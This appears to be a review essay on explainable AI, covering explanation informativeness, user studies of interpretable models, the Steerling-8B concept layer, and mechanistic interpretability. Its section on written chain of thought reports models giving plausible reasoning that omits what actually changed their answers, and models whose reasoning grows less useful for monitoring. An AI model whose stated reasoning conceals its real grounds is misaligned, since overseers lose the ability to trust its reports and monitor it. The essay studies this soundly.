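An explanation can be true of the model and still add nothing to what the reader knows. An extreme example is "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'." *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when an explanation of one decision gives any information about other decisions.

Let f be the opaque model, x₀ the applicant, and F the set of all models that the reader thinks f could be. The prediction and the explanation narrow this set in two steps:

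P = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

E = all g in P for which the explanation would also be correct

The explanation is *informative* if there is a nonzero probability that E allows fewer patterns of answers than P on a random sample of other applicants. It must therefore rule out some behaviour that the prediction alone left open. This is a weak requirement, and Günther and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

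Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the network would approve her if her debt were 10,000. If the network could be any function, it might approve her at 10,000 and refuse her at 9,999. But if she knows that more debt, more late payments or less income can never improve her chances, she can infer that the network would also approve her with any smaller debt. She can also infer that it would approve anyone with a debt of up to 10,000, at least her income and no more late payments than she has.

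Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. One type is the anchor, a simple rule such as "debt above 12,000". The model usually gives the same answer for inputs that meet the rule.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited and cannot change abruptly |
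| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth |

Two kinds of explanation are still informative for complex models: anchors without exceptions and counterfactuals that are truly the nearest. Each guarantees the model's answer for a whole region of inputs. In practice, though, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest. Collecting more explanations does not avoid the negative results, which hold for any finite number of explanations if the anchors do not overlap.

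The SHAP result holds even for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily complicated. For these models, SHAP correctly reports how much each input contributes relative to its average contribution. The reader learns the exact contribution of a debt of 15,000 on this scale, but nothing certain about the contribution of a debt of 14,999.

These proofs cover tabular data and assume that the explanations are calculated exactly. They also count an explanation as uninformative if it rules nothing out, even if it makes some models much less likely. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. For SHAP, the proof also requires inputs that vary continuously, so that two people almost never share a value. Bank records often don't meet this condition, since many applicants have exactly two late payments.

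The results therefore do not conflict with Selbæk and Hammer's finding that SHAP explanations could reproduce about 80% of the variation in the outputs of models that people had actually trained. That figure is an average over those models, while the proofs concern what a reader can rule out for certain. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging, but not where people need to rely on them, as in legal settings.

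This partly supports Rudin, because an explanation of one case is a reliable guide to others only when the model is known to be simple in some way. But a model can be simple in this sense without being interpretable. A network with 50,000 weights could have a proven limit on how fast its output and gradient can change, even if nobody could interpret it. A bank could then publish that limit with each explanation.

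All of this applies to suppliers who act in good faith. A dishonest supplier can make explanations look innocent, and Günther and colleagues cite research showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

Some philosophers reply that an explanation can give understanding even if it simplifies and is false in places. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compares a surrogate model to an underground map. The map distorts the distances between stations, which makes the network easier to understand, but it must show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Similarly, an engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Fleisher also compares explanations of opaque models to idealised scientific models.

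In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez later agreed with Rudin that surrogates are always false. Since scientific explanations have to be true, Páez concluded that the field should aim for understanding instead. People show understanding by using a system successfully and correctly working out what would happen if things were different.

This reply applies to some errors but not others. Suppose a surrogate puts the bank's income threshold at 30,500 when it is 30,000. Someone who relies on it will rarely go wrong, like a passenger who uses the underground map. The postcode surrogate is more like a map that shows a line where there is none. An applicant who moved north because of it would be refused again. Both surrogates might match the model's decisions on 95% of applicants, so the match rate alone cannot show which one is an acceptable simplification. Páez's test of what would happen if things were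 different can distinguish them, and so can flipping the postcodes.

The comparison with science has another weak point. Engineers can tell where Newtonian physics fails by comparing it with a better theory, but nobody has a readable theory of the bank's neural network. Páez accepts that a surrogate must be as faithful as possible and come with a statement of its limits, but someone has to find those limits first. They can do so by querying the network, though only for the inputs they think to try.

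### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Scientists often want an explanation of a model to teach them about the thing it predicts, such as a disease or the climate. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model cannot do this on its own. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to work in the same way as the thing it predicts.

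Their argument has the same form as the postcode example, but applies to the step from the model to the world. Suppose that in every hospital where researchers can test, sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones for X-rays. A model that uses posture and one that uses signs of disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data. Researchers could tell the models apart only by deliberately arranging a case such as a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would need to know enough about the disease and the imaging to do so.

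Oh and Jin then consider a model that is right about every possible input. Two such models could still reach their answers by different internal steps, with only one model resembling the real mechanism. A faithful explanation would describe each model correctly, but a scientist could not use accuracy and faithfulness to tell which explanation also matches the real mechanism. Building causal assumptions into the model would help, but the knowledge would then come from those assumptions, not the explanation.

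A faithful explanation can still achieve two weaker goals. It can support a "how-possibly" claim, which is a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work. It can also contribute to what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject and how its parts are connected, even if those connections are only statistical. Both need outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from better-known systems or an experiment.

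This does not refute Páez's defence of surrogates, which is about understanding the model. Oh and Jin's gap does not affect the rejected applicant, who only wants to know what the bank's model does, but it does affect a doctor who learns that a model relies on a blood marker and concludes that the marker causes the disease. The doctor could make the same mistake with an interpretable model.

### Certifying an explanation without understanding the model

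Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. This seems to make certification pointless. Schuster and Boge (2025) face the same difficulty in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, since there is usually no correct explanation to check against. They propose checking for consistency. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases, and methods with the same goal should then agree with each other. They regard consistency as necessary but note that it does not ensure correctness, since all the methods might share the same error.

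Direct tests can do better for narrow claims. The analyst who flipped 100 postcodes proved, without reading the model's weights, that changing postcode alone would not have altered any of those decisions. Resubmitting an altered application verifies a counterfactual in the same way. Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would replace the model does not apply to such claims, because a claim about postcodes can be true without containing enough information to decide loans.

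Claims about every possible applicant are much harder to check. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations, and a computer could try them all. With 130 such inputs, there are more than 10³⁹ combinations, so testers can only take a sample or use what they know about how the model is built. For example, if the bank's software deletes the postcode before the data reaches the network, an engineer who understands nothing else about the network can still certify that it never receives the postcode. Testers can also draw conclusions about untried combinations if they know a limit on a tree's depth or on how fast a network's output can change. Certifying a full account of the network's reasoning would require far more, including checks on its internal steps, which research on the inner workings of language models also aims to provide.

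## Whether people understand interpretable models better

An interpretable model's fidelity is not in doubt, but people may still not understand it. Rudin and Markus et al. both treat some models, such as short decision trees and small weighted sums, as understandable in themselves. Several experiments have tested that assumption.

### Showing people the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model, which is a weighted sum like the bank's score.

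The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it looked to them.

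After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures:

- **Simulation:** how close the guess was to the model's prediction.
- **Following:** how close the final estimate was to the model's prediction for ordinary apartments. The model was more accurate than the participants, so following it was usually wise.
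- **Correcting mistakes:** how far people departed from the model on two odd apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms and which the model overpriced.

People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at simulating it, as supporters of interpretable models would expect. But people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw no weights. Eight inputs is just one more than the seven-element limit that Goethals and her co-authors set for a readable model.

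People who saw the small model followed its predictions no more closely than people followed those of the hidden eight-input model. On average, participants would have done better copying the model's predictions than adjusting them.

People who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results.

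Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights distracted people from noticing that the apartment was odd. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting mistakes than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't read the warning, but made no significant difference if they had.

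If "explainable" means that a person can work out what the model will predict, the two-input model qualifies and the eight-input model does not, although both are plain weighted sums. If it means that people make better use of the model or catch its errors, these experiments are evidence that neither model qualifies.

### Formulas and trees compared with opaque models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with opaque ones in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, and the housing models predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

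Each participant used one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP values. Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the most important input overall. They then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

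The table compares the interpretable models with the opaque ones. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | School workers | Real estate workers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | No significant difference (p = 0.296) | No significant difference (p = 0.296) |
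| Naming the most important input | No significant difference (p = 0.087) | No significant difference (p = 0.108) |
| Felt understanding | No significant difference (p = 0.094) | Lower for interpretable models (p = 0.014) |
| Felt confusion | Higher for interpretable models (p = 0.004) | Higher for interpretable models (p < 0.001) |

Bell and colleagues summarise their results as showing no difference on any of the four measures, but their statistics show that people found the interpretable models more confusing. The researchers suggest that a formula or a tree diagram gives some people more information than they can handle. Participants who reported confusion were much worse at predicting the models' outputs.

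The two tasks are a weak test of understanding. Each person did each task once per model, and anyone can guess a yes-or-no output correctly half the time. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two kinds of model are equally understandable. Bell and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which decision trees were among the models users understood best.

The opaque models were partly explained too, because everyone had the list of important inputs. The experiment therefore compared interpretable models with something like opaque models explained afterwards, and found no advantage for the interpretable ones. This is evidence against calling a system explainable just because its model is a tree or a weighted sum. It does not affect Rudin's argument about fidelity, because Bell and colleagues did not test whether the explanations of the random forest were faithful.

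People may also understand some interpretable models better than others. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on two kinds of additive model. One, which Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, includes terms for pairs of inputs. The other, called CALM, lets the effect of one input depend on conditions set by others. People answered questions about CALM more accurately and found it easier to use. However, everyone answered the questions in the same order, which may have affected the result.

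### The input at the top of the tree

In a study by Bell and colleagues, people were worst at naming the most important input when they had a decision tree. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 named the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade of the house. With the other three models, 78% of people agreed on the grade. People with a tree tended to pick the input at the root, where the first question is, or one at the end of a branch, even though the instructions told them how important each input was.

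The root of a decision tree is an unreliable guide to how much a feature matters. Suppose the bank's tree first splits applicants by whether they earn at least 30,000. The bank then refuses those who earn less if they owe more than 10,000, and the others if they owe more than 12,000. Income affects the decision only for applicants who owe between 10,000 and 12,000. If four applicants in 100 are in that range, debt alone determines the decision for the other 96.

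A tree diagram represents the model exactly, so these errors come from the reader. They count against the idea that people can understand an interpretable model without further explanation. But the way participants were questioned may have caused some of the errors. Bell and colleagues showed them one house, then asked about the model as a whole, and concede that this confused people. Someone who follows a single house down the tree could reasonably answer with the last question on its path.

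In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) also studied how people misread faithful explanations. They showed 200 people a logistic regression or a decision tree, explained in four ways: the structure of the model, a map of which inputs get which answer, a counterfactual, or the importance of each input. Participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that went beyond it. For example, a counterfactual might say that the applicant would have got her loan with 5,000 less debt. That does not show that debt is the bank's most important input, because a clean payment record would also have got her the loan.

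People understood the importance scores and the map significantly better than the model's structure or the counterfactual. But they also read more into the two easier explanations than was there, and those who did so were overconfident. Showing people the model's structure misled them less. This complicates the first route, since a summary of an interpretable model may be easier to understand than the model. It also complicates any definition that counts ease of understanding in an explanation's favor, because ease made people less aware of what the explanation left out.

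### Predicting outputs as a test of understanding

Many of these experiments measure understanding by simulation, asking people to predict the model's output. Researchers can check these predictions against the actual output, so they do not have to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand the model. The test is weaker than Lipton's simulatability, because people can get the right answer without doing the model's calculations. For example, someone who knows New York prices can guess what a good price model will predict without knowing anything about the model.

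Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which such knowledge was useless. They showed 200 people with university degrees wiggly curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the curve, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. A heat map marked the stretch that mattered, but people had to work out the rule themselves. Participants had 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it.

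Baer and colleagues used their own rule instead of a trained model, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it worse by a chosen amount. They shifted the heat map so it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean share of labels predicted | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
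| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The study was inconclusive on whether an overlap of 85% was worse than a perfect one, but at 70% people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result is relevant to the fidelity threshold that Markus and colleagues left open, although the figure would probably differ for other tasks and kinds of explanation.

Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. So a faithful explanation in a simple format was not enough for most of them. This result favours the either-route definition over any standard based on fidelity alone.

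The results also show a weakness in using simulation to measure understanding. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heat map without learning how the AI decided. A test of prediction would count both groups as having understood.

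Other experiments suggest that the form of an explanation affects how well people can simulate a system. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people predicted an AI's estimates of house prices after seeing counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved their understanding significantly compared with a control group, but counterfactuals that gave a single point did not. This fits Günther and colleagues' finding that an explanation is more informative if it covers a region of inputs.

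Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead of people to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these simulated users can make predictions without relying on the explanations, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation would help a person.

### Feeling that one understands

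Researchers can test people's understanding or, more easily, ask them whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions of both kinds. In some studies, people rate statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable." In others, they answer a question with a correct answer, such as which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that much of the field relies on ratings, and that laypeople's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation.

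In the study by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people with a perfect heat map agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where people were almost guessing, 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat map was perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but usually hardly at all when it was imperfect. People with a poor explanation therefore couldn't reliably tell from their own sense of understanding that it was poor.

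People's ratings of their own understanding can also fail to show a real improvement. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked improved their measured understanding, but not their sense of understanding it. This is one of the clearer results in favour of interpretable models.

Confidence did not match behaviour in the apartment experiments either. In the first, people who saw the small model's weights were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely.

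These gaps matter for studies that measure only feelings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people viewing charts about AI models. The study did not test what they had learned, so its result is evidence of explainability only if a system counts as explainable when its users feel that they understand it. By that standard, the models that Bell and colleagues called interpretable did worse than the opaque ones.

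### Experts and better decisions

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people do their own task, such as spotting a faulty product. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation. If people given advice without an explanation made 70% of decisions correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding an explanation would raise that to 70.9%.

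Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict a model's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether people understood the models. But it is evidence against defining an explainable system as one whose explanations reliably improve decisions.

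Some experiments with experts are more positive. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested factory workers who inspected electronic products and medical experts who looked for lung lesions. It compared an opaque AI score alone with the same score plus a heat map, and the heat map improved performance. Experts can check the marked spot for a defect themselves, so the heat map may have helped them inspect the product or the lung without helping them understand the model better.

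Explanations also seem to influence people less than experience of a model's results. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people gave more weight to an AI's advice after they learned how its earlier predictions had turned out. Interpretability had a modest effect that depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers evaluate explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles and sorted their measures of explainability into six groups. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether explanations work because one tested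 participants' knowledge of the model and the other tested the quality of their decisions.

### An auditor with more time

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks. Participants in the study by Bell and colleagues spent nine or ten minutes on average, and their answers didn't affect any real student or house. An auditor could spend weeks on a loan model, examine each term and ask specialists about any that looked odd.

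Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that a detailed analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. But seeing the weights made it harder for participants to correct the fault. Caruana and colleagues also found the asthma term in the pneumonia model by reading the model.

This defence can also cover models that are too large for anyone to simulate. Billa and colleagues count a nearest-neighbour model as transparent because the most similar stored cases fully determine each prediction. An auditor could look up the cases behind any decision and check them, even if the model stores thousands of cases, too many for anyone to memorise.

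However, this defence makes interpretability depend on the audience. Rudin's own examples include judges who use risk scores in their daily work, and their situation is closer to these experiments than to an audit.

The claim that faults are easier to find in interpretable models needs separate evidence. Researchers could plant the same fault in an interpretable model and an opaque one, give two teams of auditors equal time and the best available tools, and compare how often each team finds it. The apartment and pneumonia examples show that experts can find faults by reading a model, but neither included a second team working on an opaque model.

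## Which route is open to language models

The interpretable models in these experiments were small enough to show on a screen, but a large language model has billions of learned numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it fits a given position. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear in the output. If the bank used such a model to read loan applications and write the decisions, nobody could trace by hand how an application led to the word "refuse".

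Under the either-route definition, a language model could still be explainable if its developer built it so that people can follow it, or if it were an ordinary model that someone explained faithfully and understandably.

### A layer of named concepts

Most attempts to build readable language models change only part of the network. One common design is the concept bottleneck, which estimates how strongly some recognisable concepts are present and then calculates the answer from those estimates with a simple function. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards whatever the chosen concepts don't cover. Later versions therefore add a side channel that lets other information bypass the concepts.

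Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, used this design for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. As in other language models, a large network turns the text into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers for each position. Normally a final layer calculates the token scores directly from this list. Steerling first rebuilds the list as a sum:

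hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from a library of 33,732 labels. To make it, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped similar tags and had the model name each group. The network learns about three times as many unnamed concepts on its own to capture what the named ones miss. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

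The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits exactly into the same parts. If the token "refuse" scores 4.0, with 2.5 from "finance", 0.9 from "law" and 0.6 unexplained, the concepts account for (2.5 + 0.9) / 4.0, or 85%, of the score.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

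- *Nativeness:* the things the explanation mentions are part of the calculation that produces the output. The 2.5 from "finance" is one of the numbers in the sum.
- *Agreement:* the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance. If someone removes "law" at this layer, the score should fall by 0.9 to 3.1, and it does so exactly.
- *Validity:* the change is of a kind that the model encountered in training.
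- *Interpretation:* the label accurately describes what the concept encodes.
- *Coverage:* the concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Validity addresses the problem that when a test removes an input, the result depends on what replaces it. Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens, so the marker for a hidden token is a replacement that appeared in its training. However, its input explanations use Integrated Gradients, which moves step by step from the marker's numbers to the actual token's numbers, and training covered only the two ends of that path.

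Steerling also needed special training to handle changes to its concepts. After the first stage of training, it often did not respond properly when Guide Labs strengthened a concept inside the network. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however much Guide Labs strengthened them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such changes from the first stage, and they added training phases that included them.

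Interpretation is the hardest condition to check because a concept can carry information that its label does not cover, a problem called concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender. In the bank's model, a concept labelled "employment" might also encode whether the applicant is a woman. Removing the "employment" concept would change the score by exactly the predicted amount, so the explanation would meet the first three conditions while concealing discrimination.

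To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the network's concept estimates with the correct labels during training. It had to phase this out by the end of the second stage, because correct labels are not available when people use the model.

### What the coverage figure includes

Steerling's measured coverage was 87.6% after the second stage of training, counting named and unnamed concepts together. If "law" were an unnamed concept in the example, coverage would still be 85%, but only 62.5% of the score would have a label. Guide Labs could have reached 100% coverage by removing the remainder from the model, but it kept the remainder because the model performed much worse without it.

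Even high coverage by named concepts may not explain why the model chose one word over another. Suppose "approve" was the runner-up to "refuse":

| Part of the score | "refuse" | "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Law | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Coverage | 85% | 94% | 0% |

The concepts explain most of each score but none of the difference between the two scores. Rudin's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" had the same weakness. The bank could avoid it by explaining the difference itself, which can be split into the same parts just as exactly as each score can.

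### Whether the labels mean what they say

Guide Labs tested the labels on people in two steps. First, nine people looked at lists of words for 100 concepts. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but people did not see the label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of 303 responses, and rated them borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

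Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Guide Labs' machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

People therefore found the names reasonable for the word lists. But the lists came from labelled passages, not from Steerling, so the study could not show whether the model's "finance" variable encodes finance. Another test checked this more directly by having a language model rate how well each concept's label matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept with leakage could still score well, since a "sports" concept that also encodes gender may raise sports words the most.

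### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale. Coverage rose and concepts matched their labels better as computing power increased. The comparison is harder to interpret at the smallest sizes, because the concept layer made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with about 4% of Steerling-8B.

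They compared the full-size model with other developers' models. The table shows average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
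| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models averaged 57.8, so Steerling scored about 11% lower, close to the gap of roughly 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, the others averaged 45.4 and the gap grew to 26%. These gaps do not show how much interpretability alone lowers scores, because the other models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They are also small, older models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a concept layer would reduce the performance of a leading model of 2026.

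### An interpretable model or a built-in explanation

The concept layer shows that "finance" added 2.5 to the score for "refuse", but not why the network found so much "finance" in the application or why it didn't find more "hardship". The ordinary network below the layer, which holds most of the model's parameters, determines both. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular kinds of explanation, without claiming that people can understand the whole model.

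Steerling therefore does not meet the first half of the either-route definition if meeting it means that a person can follow the model. Nobody could work out Steerling's output from its input the way the applicant can with the bank's formula. The same is true of Rudin's bird classifier.

The explanation is also not post-hoc in the usual sense, because no separate method produces it after training. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. Steerling meets this test. They also count designs with side channels as intrinsic, though they acknowledge that these make the distinction less clear and give up some fidelity for capability. The test concerns where the interpretable components are, so a model can pass it even if most of it is not interpretable.

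"Built-in explanation" is a more accurate description. The explanation avoids one of Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations, since the concept contributions cannot differ from the final layer's calculation. Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation could replace the model doesn't apply here, because the bank would still need the network to estimate the concepts. For the same reason, the explanation is not complete as Markus and colleagues define it. A person could not compute the output from the application and the list of concepts without the network's concept estimates.

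Other designs are also only partly interpretable. The Backpack language model, which Gao and colleagues also describe, gives each word a fixed set of vectors for its different senses and predicts the output from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect the senses, but a network still calculates their weights from the context.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

The easiest explanation to get from an ordinary language model is the one it writes itself. Many models produce a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer. The bank's model might write that the applicant has high debt and two late payments, and that it should therefore refuse the loan. Anyone can read this, but standard training does not ensure that it is faithful.

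Madsen and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Chen and colleagues from 2025, that found a model can write a correct-sounding argument but reach its answer for different internal reasons. A tester can look for such cases by adding something to the input that should not matter. Suppose the bank adds the note "the branch manager expects a refusal" to 100 applications, and 40 decisions change from approval to refusal. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of those 40 cases, the other 30 explanations leave out what changed the decision. They may still be plausible, since most applications contain some reason for a refusal.

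Written reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses its own earlier text as input as it continues. If the model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text. A reader can then learn a lot from the text, even if it omits some influences on the answer.

This safeguard weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In the December 2026 post *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings don't measure how many explanations are unfaithful, but they suggest that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of how it reached its answer,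 even if each sentence in it is true.

### Explanations from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also use mechanistic interpretability, in which they look inside a model and try to work out how it calculates its outputs from its weights and its activations (the numbers it produces while processing a text). If they succeeded completely, they would have the faithful account that Markus and colleagues require.

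Interpretability methods can find patterns where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it falsely showed parts of the salmon's brain responding to the photographs. Several interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include some that produce heat maps and some that test causes by changing a network's internal values.

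Another difficulty is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough evidence would rule out all but one answer. According to Méloux and colleagues, common interpretability questions don't meet this standard, and this failure is critical to understanding the field's false discoveries. Madsen and colleagues cite this work for the claim that post-hoc attributions are not identifiable.

Suppose a small network sends an application to a human reviewer if the applicant has high debt or late payments, but not both. Part A of the network calculates "at least one problem" minus "both problems", and part B calculates "only debt" plus "only late payments". The network adds half of A to half of B and sends the application to the reviewer if the total is above 0.25.

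| High debt | Late payments | Part A | Part B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

A researcher switches off part B and finds that all four decisions stay the same, because part A alone still gives totals of 0 or 0.5. She concludes that the network works by part A's method. A colleague switches off part A instead, finds that the decisions still don't change, and concludes that the network works by part B's method. Both explanations pass the test, which checks whether one part is enough to produce the decisions, but they describe different steps and each omits half of the network.

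The alternative explanations can all be listed for a network this small, but a language model has far too many. Méloux and colleagues propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which other explanations they are considering, test their own against them and report how uncertain the result is. This would show readers which alternatives the evidence has ruled out, though it would not make every question identifiable.

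### Reading single neurons

Researchers disagree about which units to study. Many believed that most neurons, the single calculating units in a network, handle several unrelated functions, so they trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activity down into cleaner features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that these features differ when the autoencoder's training starts from different random numbers, so the features may reflect the autoencoder as much as the language model.

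Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is largely unnecessary. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, suggest that roughly 90% have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

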